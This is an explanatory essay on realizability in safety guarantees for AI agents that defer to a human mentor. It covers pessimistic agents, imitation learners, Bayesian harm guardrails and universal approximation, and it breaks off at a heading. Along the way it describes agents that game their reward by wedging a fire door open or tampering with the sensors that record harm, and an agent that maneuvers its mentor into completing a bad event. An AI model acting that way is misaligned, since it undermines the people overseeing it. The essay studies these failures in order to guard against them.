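# Do overparameterized neural networks make the realizability assumption approximately true?

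## Agents that ask a mentor, and the assumption behind their guarantees

In machine learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the truth a learner is trying to learn is among the hypotheses it can consider. Much of the theory of safe agents depends on it. In one family of designs, an agent can ask a mentor, which is a trusted human or policy, to choose an action in its place. The designers prove that an agent that asks at the right moments will avoid disasters the mentor would have avoided, but their proofs usually assume realizability. Some researchers hope that large neural networks make the assumption nearly true in practice, since a large enough network can represent almost any function. Critics answer that data and training, rather than capacity, determine which functions a network computes.

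### A robot with three maps

A robot carries parcels across one floor of an office building. It can take the main hall, which is slow, or the east corridor, which is fast if nothing blocks it. The designers have no floor plan they trust, so they give the robot three candidate maps. For each map, they score from 0 to 1 how well a delivery would go if that map were correct. The maps agree about the hall but differ about the corridor.

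| Map | East corridor | Prior weight | Score by the hall | Score by the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | level floor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | level floor, slow door | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | staircase going down | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The three maps are the robot's *model class*, the set of hypotheses it can consider about its environment. The *prior weight* of a map is the probability the robot gives it before seeing any data. The building does have a staircase, so map C is the correct one.

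Each map also gives probabilities for what the camera will detect. Suppose the camera detects a handrail at the corridor entrance, which has probability 0.1 under maps A and B and 0.8 under map C. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the matching probability, giving 0.06, 0.03 and 0.08, then rescales these to add up to 1, giving new weights of about 0.35, 0.18 and 0.47. These weights form the *posterior*, the probabilities a Bayesian learner gives its hypotheses after seeing data.

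Before the handrail comes into view, a robot that maximizes its average score takes the corridor and falls down the stairs. The corridor's average is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, while the hall's is only 0.5. A *pessimistic agent* chooses the action with the best worst case over the hypotheses it still finds plausible. The corridor's worst case is 0, under map C, and the hall's is 0.5, so the pessimistic robot takes the hall even though map C has a weight of only 0.1.

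The pessimistic robot needs a cutoff for which maps count as "still plausible." It is a simplified version of the idealized agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. That agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps adding them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. If β is 0.95, the robot keeps map C, because maps A and B together reach only 0.9. If β is 0.85, maps A and B are enough, so the robot drops map C and takes the corridor like the other robot.

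One morning the cleaners close the hall. Standing still leaves the parcel undelivered and scores 0, and the corridor's worst case is also 0. Because no option has a worst case above 0, the robot lets its mentor, a porter who works in the building, decide. This is called *deferral*, and each instance is a *query*. The porter knows about the stairs and keeps the robot where it is until the hall reopens. Cohen and Hutter's agent also defers when no plan has a worst case above 0. It defers, too, when a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior predicts that the mentor would score clearly more than the pessimistic plan.

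*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes another way to build such an agent. The agent maximizes its average score, but the range of rewards it considers possible is widened to include a very large loss, far below anything it will really receive. In novel situations it cannot rule out that loss, so its predicted value drops, and a mentor takes over whenever the value falls to a fixed threshold.

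An agent can also be uncertain about the mentor. Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents an imitation learner that tries to act as a demonstrator would and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. In the robot's case, the model class would contain candidate models of the porter instead of candidate maps.

### When the correct map is missing

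Without map C, maps A and B have weights of two thirds and one third, and the corridor's worst-case value rises to 0.7, which is higher than the hall's. The pessimistic robot therefore drives into the corridor and falls. It doesn't query the mentor on the way, because none of its hypotheses gives it a reason to.

The handrail does not help, because both remaining maps gave it a probability of 0.1. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so evidence that is equally unlikely under all of them leaves their weights unchanged. More pessimism does not help either, because even with β at 0.999 the robot looks for the worst case among the same two maps.

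This is the situation that realizability excludes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) calls a problem of predicting probabilities realizable, or "well-specified" in statisticians' terms, if the true distribution of outcomes, given the inputs, is in the class. For a Bayesian learner, the true distribution must also have positive prior weight. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines realizability this way and notes that game theorists speak of a prior with a "grain of truth". All three mentor designs above assume realizability, and the bounds in the formal results get worse as the prior weight on the truth shrinks.

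The assumption is also standard well outside safety research. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "universally adopted" in the work it surveys on agents that learn from reward, and says its main role is to limit how errors compound over a sequence of decisions. For example, a robot that misreads one corner ends up somewhere its map describes even less well, and has to choose its next move there.

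*Misspecification* is the failure of realizability, when no model in the class is the truth. It is often harmless. If every map has the wrong colour for the walls, no map is strictly correct, but the robot can still deliver its parcels. This motivates a weaker assumption, *approximate realizability*, which requires only that the class contain a model within a stated error of the truth, under a stated measure of error. The choice of measure matters. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) uses a strict one, under which a single policy in the class must come within a small error of the expert's in every state and for every action. Average error is a much more lenient measure. A map that is right about 999 of 1,000 floor squares, but shows level floor where the stairs begin, has a small average error even though it is completely wrong about the one square that can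 destroy the robot.

Another response is to drop the assumption and accept a weaker guarantee. An *agnostic guarantee* does not assume that the truth is in the class, and compares the learner with the best member of the class. Foster and Rakhlin measure the gap as excess loss, which is the learner's expected loss minus the smallest expected loss of any member. A richer class makes the guarantee stronger because its best member is better, but the learner then needs more data to meet it.

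Suppose a Bayesian learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcome. As *Embedded Agency* explains, the learner's total loss never exceeds that of any one hypothesis by more than ln(1/w), where w is the hypothesis's prior weight. If the robot with two maps puts a weight of two thirds on map A, its total loss over its whole working life exceeds map A's by at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats (units of natural logarithm), in any building.

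This guarantee is also of little use at the top of the stairs, because it only ensures that the robot predicts almost as well as map A would have, and map A has no stairs. *Embedded Agency* explains that without realizability, the bound on prediction loss still holds, but the posterior can oscillate forever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated. The optimality results it cites for the actions of idealized Bayesian agents all assume realizability.

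In general, the designers cannot check from data whether the truth is in the class. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) gives the example of a class whose only member predicts 1/2 for every input. That prediction is exactly right if the outcomes are fair coin flips, but it is off by 1/2 on every input if a fixed but patternless rule assigns each input a 0 or a 1. When there are so many possible inputs that hardly any occurs twice, no test can reliably tell the two cases apart.

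### Why neural networks look like the answer

Cohen and Hutter suggest the obvious remedy, a bigger class. Theirs is the set of all semicomputable stochastic world-models, roughly every environment that a computer program with access to random bits could simulate. They consider it large enough to make the assumption harmless, but nobody can compute the posterior. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) abandons Bayesian inference for the sake of tractability and assumes instead that what the mentor says about one situation carries over to similar ones. *Embedded Agency* adds another obstacle, which is that an agent inside its environment cannot hold an exact model of that environment because the model would have to include the agent. Cohen's post avoids this problem by modelling only the demonstrator, which can be smaller than the imitator.

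So a longer list of hypotheses makes the assumption more plausible but the computation harder. Neural networks seem to avoid this tradeoff, because they can represent an enormous range of functions and engineers train them every day.

A neural network is a function that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what it computes. In the robot's case, the input might be a position, a camera image and a proposed move, and the output a probability for each thing that could happen next. Training by *gradient descent* starts from random parameters. It measures the loss on the training data, works out which way to change each parameter to lower that loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats this many times. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, an explainer for general readers, classes gradient descent as local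 search, which begins with one candidate and keeps making small changes that improve it. Training ends with one function, whereas the robot with its maps had a weighted list.

An *overparameterized network* has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. For example, infinitely many curves with ten adjustable coefficients pass through any three points at different horizontal positions, and between the points they can do almost anything. Since many functions fit the data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. The procedure's tendency to settle on some of these functions rather than others, without an explicit rule for doing so, is its *implicit bias*. This bias is often helpful. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* reports that networks with slightly more parameters than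 examples do poorly on new cases, but that performance improves again as they grow much larger. The essay attributes this improvement to larger networks having room for algorithmically simpler functions that also fit the examples.

At least two papers express some hope that neural networks can supply realizability. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* remarks in an appendix that powerful function approximators such as deep networks can ensure it, but then relaxes the assumption. Ebtekar and Cohen are more guarded. Their agent is uncomputable, but they cite recent work suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate the ideal Bayesian predictor over all programs. If so, they write, it may be feasible to build their agent with existing machine learning techniques.

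### Four claims in one

The sentence "a large network makes realizability approximately true" runs together four claims.

- The truth is *representable*: some setting of the parameters computes it, or something very close to it.
- The truth is *weighted*: the prior, whether a designer wrote it down or it is implicit in the training procedure, gives the truth a probability that is not negligible.
- The truth is *found*: training on the available data arrives at it.
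- The truth is *kept in play*: when the agent decides whether to defer, its estimate of its own uncertainty still counts the truth among the possibilities.

If the truth is not representable, even approximately, the other three claims fail with it. The converse is where the trouble lies.

A model class with every possible way of marking 1,000 floor squares as either level or a drop contains 2^1000 maps, including the correct one for any building. With equal prior weights, each map starts at about 10^−301. After the robot has crossed 999 squares safely, two maps remain, and they give even odds on the last square. Even though the class contains every map, the robot has learned nothing about any square it has not crossed. A pessimistic robot would call the porter at every step. To do better, it needs a prior that favours some floor plans over others, which capacity does not supply. Under such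 a prior, level floors would tend to continue and handrails would tend to mean stairs.

Whether training finds the correct parameter setting also depends on the data. Suppose engineers train a network on the records of 10,000 deliveries, all made through the hall. The network has enough parameters to represent a staircase in the corridor, but a setting with the staircase and a setting without it can have the same loss on those records, in which case the loss doesn't favour the correct one. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) makes the point for learned predictors in general, stating that a perfect score on the training distribution guarantees agreement with the ideal predictor only in situations that the distribution covers.

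A hypothesis can also protect an agent without ever becoming its best guess, as long as the agent keeps considering it. The robot with β at 0.95 never settled on map C as its best guess, but map C still protected it. With β at 0.85, the robot had the same maps and the same weights but lost the protection. Neural agents often use an *ensemble*, several separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. If five networks all learn from the hall records and all predict that the level floor continues into the corridor, their agreement means that the agent doesn't query the mentor, even though every one of them could have represented the stairs.

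For an agent that defers to a mentor, the most important claim is that the true hypothesis stays under consideration. In Cohen and Hutter's idealized design, this follows from giving that hypothesis weight at the start. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis at once, so it can't miss the truth through an incomplete search, and a true hypothesis that starts with a reasonable weight is unlikely ever to lose most of it. A trained network doesn't keep a weighted list of hypotheses, so someone has to establish separately whether training found the truth and whether the uncertainty estimate still includes it.

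The capacity argument supports only the claim that a network can represent the truth. The argument that networks are approximate Bayesian predictors has not settled whether the truth is also given weight, found and retained. Suwandi uses that second argument as motivation but says it does not certify the required accuracy for any deployed predictor. Suwandi also points out that replacing the ideal predictor with an approximation can change which actions an agent favours and when it yields control.

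## How the safety proofs use the true model

Cohen and Hutter prove their theorems for an agent that acts indefinitely, unlike the robot with three maps, which chose once between two routes. The agent's environment never resets, and its responses can depend on anything that has happened so far. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which assign a probability to every possible next observation and reward, given the history so far and an action. Cohen and Hutter write μ for the true world-model and w(μ) for its prior weight.

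### One step of the pessimistic agent

At every step, the agent goes through the same routine.

1. It updates its posterior over world-models by Bayes' rule. It also keeps a posterior over models of the mentor, which it updates only after steps on which the mentor acted.
2. It forms a *top set*, the heaviest world-models that together exceed β.
3. It chooses a policy, which is a rule for picking actions given the history. The value of a policy under a world-model is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent finds each policy's lowest value over the top set, called its pessimistic value, and selects the policy for which this is highest.
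4. It decides whether to query the mentor. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors and works out the value of acting like that mentor in that world. If this beats the best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the agent queries. It also queries if the best pessimistic value is 0.

The margin is sometimes tiny, so a mentor who could do better always has some chance of being asked. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of a query goes to 0. Both results require μ to be in the class of world-models and the mentor's true policy to be in the class of mentor-models, and neither gives a rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter note that the usual finite bounds on lost reward are impossible in environments this general, because some mistakes are irreversible.

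The safety proof also assumes that true rewards are always greater than 0. It uses the fact that a prediction of zero reward is therefore always worse than anything that really happens.

### A copy of the true model that predicts disaster

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Predicting a disaster, as map C did with the stairs, does not always protect the agent, because rewards do not always penalize what the designers would call a disaster. Suppose the robot's reward depends on speed, and it could save a minute on every delivery by wedging open a fire door. The true model correctly predicts that wedging the door raises the reward, so a pessimistic robot that considered only the true model would wedge it.

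A different model prevents this. Let E be the event, here that the robot wedges the door. Cohen and Hutter define μ_E as a copy of μ that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. This copy is false, but nobody can discover that without wedging the door. The proof shows that μ_E probably stays in the top set for the agent's whole life, and that if it does, the agent cannot cause E.

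Before E happens, μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor each time. The ratio of μ_E's weight to μ's weight therefore stays at its prior value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ).

The proof next needs the weight of μ to stay reasonably high. Let w be its current weight and consider the reciprocal, 1/w. Suppose the next observation is x, to which μ gives probability μ(x) and the agent's weighted average of all its models gives probability ξ(x). Bayes' rule changes the reciprocal to

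(1/w) · ξ(x)/μ(x).

Since μ is the true model, x occurs with probability μ(x). The expected new value of the reciprocal 1/w is therefore the sum over every x of its new value times μ(x). The μ(x) cancels and the ξ(x) add up to 1, which leaves 1/w, so the reciprocal doesn't rise on average. This makes it a *martingale*, like a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting level, a trader could buy at the start, sell at that level and make money on average. So the chance is at most 1/c, which is Doob's inequality. The weight of the true model therefore has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its prior value. For example, it has at most a 1% chance of ever losing 99% of its prior weight.

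The models outside the top set have less than 1 − β of the weight between them, so any model with more than that must be inside. The copy μ_E has c_E times the weight of μ, and so it stays in the top set as long as the weight of μ stays above (1 − β)/c_E. By Doob's inequality, the chance that it ever falls that low is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

While μ_E is in the top set, any policy that would trigger E at the next step has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent prefers a policy with a positive value, and if there is none, it queries the mentor. Either way, the agent itself does not cause E for the first time, so the formula above bounds the probability that it ever does. Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem.

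### What the bound requires

Suppose w(μ) is 10⁻³ and c_E is 10⁻². To keep the probability of failure below 1%, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, so the top set must cover at least 99.99999% of the posterior. With β = 0.95, which saved the robot in the three-map example, the formula gives a bound of 5,000, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1.

A c_E of 10⁻² is also generous. A common choice of prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that computes it. If a program needs 100 more bits to recognize E and cut off the reward, c_E is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 1 − β has to be below about 10⁻³⁵.

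Cohen and Hutter remark that the factor of w(μ) matters less than it seems, because the designers can let the mentor act for the first N steps and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. This could make w(μ) quite large. But it would not change c_E, because that ratio stays fixed until E happens. Even if the early steps brought w(μ) close to 1, the 1% bound in the first example would still require 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁴.

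The product c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E, so the guarantee depends on the weight of the disaster copy. The proof does not cover a class that contains the truth but lacks the copy. Cohen and Hutter include the copies by letting the class contain every world-model that a program can compute within certain time and memory limits. A program for μ_E runs the program for μ, checks at each step whether E has happened, and outputs zero reward once it has. If the limits leave room for the check, μ_E is in the class whenever μ is. The designers never have to describe E, or even think of it, but some program must be able to recognize it within the limits.

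Cohen and Hutter add that any other model class would work if it also contained a disaster copy of each of its members for every event of concern. A class of neural networks would have to meet the same condition. Besides a parameter setting that computes the truth, it would need another setting for each disaster that computes the truth up to that disaster and zero reward afterwards, and both must have nonzero weight.

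The theorem also doesn't cover events that happen on the mentor's turns. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. They prove that, for any β, the pessimistic agent chooses heads clearly more than half the time in the long run. Suppose an outside observer is watching for bias in the choices. With the mentor alone, there is only a small chance that the observer ever becomes 99% sure the choices are biased, but with the agent this happens with probability 1. This is compatible with the theorem only if, when β is close to 1, the choice that finally convinces the observer is almost always the mentor's. The agent can create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor completes the event. To conclude that a catastrophe won't happen, the designers must trust the mentor to avoid one in situations the agent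 has created, which may be unlike any the mentor would have entered alone.

### Imitating the mentor

The proof needs no disaster copies if the agent only has to imitate the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) analyses a learner whose hypotheses are policies the mentor might be following. As before, there are no resets, and the environment can be anything.

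The learner keeps a policy in its top set if the policy's posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and every policy ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives that action, and queries with the remaining probability. Suppose the top set contains two models of the porter. One gives probability 0.9 to taking the hall and 0.1 to waiting, and the other gives 0.5 to each. The robot takes the hall with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.1, and queries the porter with probability 0.4.

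If the porter's true policy is in the top set, the robot is never more likely than the porter to take any given action, because the minimum probability over the set is at most the porter's own. The robot therefore never takes an action that the porter would never take. By the same martingale argument, the chance that the true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w, where w is now that policy's prior weight.

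For actions that the mentor takes rarely, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the mentor would take some action with probability p, and the learner queries with probability θ. The action can then come from the learner, with probability at most p, or from the mentor after a query, with probability θp. The total is at most (1 + θ)p. These factors multiply over a long life, so the learner stays close to the mentor only if it queries less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does: the cubes of its query probabilities, summed over its whole life, have an expected total of at most

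|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of available actions.

From this they derive a bound on the probability of any bad event, given its probability under the mentor alone. The bound assumes that the environment responds the same way regardless of who chose the action. It goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the mentor, but extremely slowly. Even in a favourable case, with two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.01 and a life of 1,000 steps, the bound drops below 1 only for events that the mentor would cause with a probability below roughly 10⁻²¹⁰⁰⁰. In practice, the useful result is the one about actions the mentor would never take.

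The toy example does much better than the bounds suggest. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, choosing four yes-or-no features at random with probabilities that suit each client. A client quits after finding strong statistical evidence that the probabilities are wrong. The learner has 531,441 models of the employee, one of which is correct. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α at 10⁻¹⁴, it made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, the chance that the true one ever leaves the top set is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The bound on queries is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far more than the number of steps.

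The example includes the true model by construction. Cohen and colleagues consider realizability infeasible in many real contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They leave the case of a nearly correct model to later research.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A third use of the true model is in a *guardrail*, a program that checks the actions another system proposes and rejects the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail whose hypotheses, called theories, each predict the probability that an action will cause harm. It assumes that one of the theories is correct, but not which one. The average of their estimates can be far too low if most of the others underestimate the danger, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct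 one.

The guardrail uses only theories that are still plausible, which it selects by the same α rule as the imitation learner. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among these theories for any action. The result holds even if the data come from a process that changes over time or responds to the agent. With a prior weight of 10⁻³ and a δ of 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁵. This bound is a hundred times looser than the pessimistic agent's 10⁻⁷, and the factor c_E accounts for the whole difference. Since each theory predicts harm directly, the guardrail doesn't need a copy of the true theory that predicts zero reward.

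The true theory also has to be right about harm, and somebody has to supply data about harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that one theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the sensors will record harm. As long as the sensors work, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can shift their relative weights toward the one the designers want. A small enough α keeps both in the set of theories the guardrail considers. If the theory of actual harm also counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

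They prove two other bounds. One applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight, and from then on the guardrail can rely on the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. The other bound drops the independence assumption and divides that highest product by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. With the numbers above, this multiplies the product by 100,000, so the result easily exceeds 1.

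To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among ten options over up to 25 steps. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to its average reward. Any reward above a threshold sets off an explosion and ends the episode, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all the theories start with equal weight.

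Over 10,000 episodes at each setting, the guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, and was sometimes worse on both explosions and reward. This is not very encouraging, since the cautious rule is meant to improve on averaging.

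Bengio and colleagues separately compared the highest estimate with the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The experiment cannot test realizability, because the true list is always among the 1,024 lists.

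The paper includes a small example of what can go wrong when the true model is missing. Suppose there are two theories of a coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, while the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. The odds follow a random walk, so each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to 1, and later to 0, infinitely often. When there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and a guardrail with α at 0.001 would use only the 0.7 theory. If tails caused harm, the guardrail would then put the probability of harm at 0.3 instead of 0.5.

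### A safety bound without the true model

The true model has a different role in the Golden Handcuffs agent, which has no top set. The agent's prior covers every environment a program can simulate. True rewards stay between 0 and 1, but the agent cannot rule out a very large loss, a reward of −L. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value drops to −1. If L is a million, a probability of about two in a million that the loss has begun and will continue forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

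The true model matters for how well the agent performs. The agent's designers prove that its regret, the reward it loses compared with its best mentor, grows more slowly than the number of steps. To achieve this, the agent lets mentors explore for on the order of T^(2/3) · log T of its first T steps, which is 10,000 of the first million if we leave out constants and the logarithm. The agent also defers when the predicted value is too low. The expected number of such steps is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)), where γ is the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward and w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model μ. This bound is finite only if that weight is positive.

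The safety bound doesn't contain μ. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event E. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where the constant C is the same for every event, then the reward-maximizing part of the agent is never the first to cause E. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the bound has no failure probability.

This is because the prior contains disaster copies of every model, including the wrong ones. For any program that has predicted the history so far, a somewhat longer program makes the same predictions but also checks for E, and outputs −L once E occurs. These copies always hold some combined share of the posterior, and its size depends on the length of the code that checks for E, not on which models currently have the most weight. If all the leading models were wrong about fire doors, their copies would still assign a small chance of a very large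 loss to wedging one open.

Both designs can also guard against repeats of E. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the first positive reward after E refutes μ_E. But a second occurrence of E is also an event that has never happened, and it has its own disaster copy as long as a program can recognize it within the limits. The theorem then covers it too if β is close enough to 1. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, the L needed to rule out an nth occurrence grows only slightly faster than n.

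However, the bound on safety deferrals grows in proportion to L, and an event that takes 100 bits to recognize needs an L of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, before counting the constant. Even if neural networks could approximate the agent's uncomputable prior, as its designers hope, the safety bound would not follow from accurate prediction alone. The approximation would also have to preserve the small probability of an enormous loss after events that never occur in its training data.

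## The argument from network capacity

Designers who know little about the true environment can guard against misspecification by choosing a larger model class. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), a paper on influencing agents whose learning rules are unknown, takes as its main principle that the less designers know beforehand, the larger the class should be. It suggests neural networks as a "safe-choice" because they can approximate very complex functions. The appendix remark in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* goes a little further, saying that deep networks can ensure realizability.

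This argument has solid mathematical support, since large enough networks can approximate any continuous function and ordinary training can make them fit almost any data. Large networks might also be able to represent the disaster copies that Cohen and Hutter's proof requires, because a network that computes the true model needs only some extra units to compute a copy.

### What the approximation theorems prove

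A network with one hidden layer computes a sum of the form

f(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

Here x is the list of input numbers, each term is a *hidden unit*, and the α's, w's and b's are the adjustable parameters. The *activation function* σ is the same for every unit. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took σ to be continuous and S-shaped, rising from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. He proved that for any continuous target function whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any error ε above 0, some sum of this form is within ε of the target at every point.

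It is easy to see why with a single input. For example, the input could be the robot's position along a corridor and the target the height of the floor. A unit with a very large w is almost a switch that outputs 0 before a certain position and 1 after it. If there is a switch every centimetre and each α equals the change in floor height over that centimetre, the sum follows the floor in small steps. Placing the switches closer together makes it more accurate. Cybenko's proof for many inputs is by contradiction, so it does not give the parameters or the number of units.

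Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that the activation function doesn't have to be S-shaped. With enough hidden units, any bounded, nonconstant function works if the error is averaged over inputs. If the function is also continuous, the error can be made small at every point of a *compact* set (one that is bounded and includes its boundary). Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that, under mild regularity requirements, the approximation works exactly when σ is not a polynomial. If σ squares its input, for example, every unit is a quadratic function of x, and the sum is still quadratic however many units the network has. The most common modern choice, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Hornik's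 theorem doesn't cover it because it is unbounded, but the 1993 theorem does because it isn't a polynomial.

These networks can be arbitrarily wide. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) also cites a result by Hanin and Sellke for narrow networks, where each hidden layer needs only one more unit than there are inputs if there are enough layers.

Current language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens such as words, each represented by a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between positions, and feed-forward layers apply the same small network at every position. In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, for a fixed sequence length and a compact set of inputs, with the error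 again averaged over inputs. Each layer can be tiny, with two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units, so the extra capacity comes from depth. The network also needs adjustable position codes, because without them shuffling the input tokens would only shuffle the outputs in the same way.

The transformer in the proof is essentially a lookup table. Its first layers round every input number to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give each token a code that depends on the whole sequence, so the "I" in "I am happy" gets a different code from the "I" in "I am Bob". The last layers map each code to the desired output.

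### Transformers as programs

Cohen and Hutter's hypotheses are computer programs, so a more direct comparison would be with *Turing completeness*, the ability to carry out any computation that a program can. Yun and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Pérez and colleagues that transformers are Turing complete if their internal numbers have infinite precision, and an earlier finding by Dehghani and colleagues that they are not with finite precision, which is all a real computer has. Turing completeness is about strings of symbols and universal approximation is about continuous quantities, so neither implies the other.

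The capacity argument does not require infinite precision, though. Cohen and Hutter's practical class contains only programs that run within fixed limits on time and memory. One can unroll such a program into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a ReLU network can implement each gate. An AND gate, for example, is a unit that adds two binary inputs and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The number of gates grows roughly in proportion to running time multiplied by memory. A program that takes 100,000 steps per prediction and uses 10,000 bits of memory would therefore need a network of about a billion units, ignoring constant factors, which is large but not absurd. The same construction works for the disaster copies.

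### Networks that fit random labels

None of these theorems shows that training would find the right parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much networks could fit in practice. They took CIFAR10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. Then they trained standard networks by gradient descent without changing the settings.

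The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The same network, trained on the true labels with no explicit safeguards against overfitting, also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on new photographs. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could also fit labels attached to pure noise instead of photographs.

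Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d parameters to define a direction along which all the inputs have different positions. It sorts the inputs by position and gives each its own unit, which switches on just before that input. The first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. Setting the units' weights in that order can therefore match each label without changing the output for earlier inputs. For 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of what Inception has.

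These results support the capacity argument better than the approximation theorems do, because gradient descent actually found the fits. But the network that learned to recognize photographs and the network that learned noise had the same model class and training procedure, so capacity cannot explain why only the first did well on new photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point. A simple model class would have failed to fit the random labels, so the classical explanation for good performance on new data, that the model class is simple, does not apply here.

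Suppose the robot trains a network to imitate the porter, and someone replaces the porter's recorded decisions with coin flips. The network can fit either record perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned the porter's policy.

Too much capacity outside the policy class can make learning impossible, even when realizability holds. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* studies a learner that compares its own observations with an expert's using discriminators, which are functions that score observations to tell the two sets apart. In one example, the expert's action leads to a random room in the east half of a huge building, and the other action leads to a random room in the west half. The learner chooses between two policies, and one is exactly the expert's, so realizability holds. But if the number of visits grows only with the logarithm of the number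 of rooms, the expert's visits and the learner's almost certainly have no room in common. A discriminator that can give each room any score then separates the two sets perfectly, even when the learner is following the expert's policy, so the learner cannot tell which policy is right. The paper concludes that designers should limit the discriminators' capacity.

Enlarging the class can also break other conditions in the proofs. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates how good each situation is. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* explains that guarantees for these agents typically require *Bellman completeness* as well as a class containing the true value function. Bellman completeness means that for any function in the class, the class also contains the result of using that function to value the next situation and working back one step. Each added function brings a new requirement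 of this kind, so a class can lose Bellman completeness as it grows.

### Where the theorems stop

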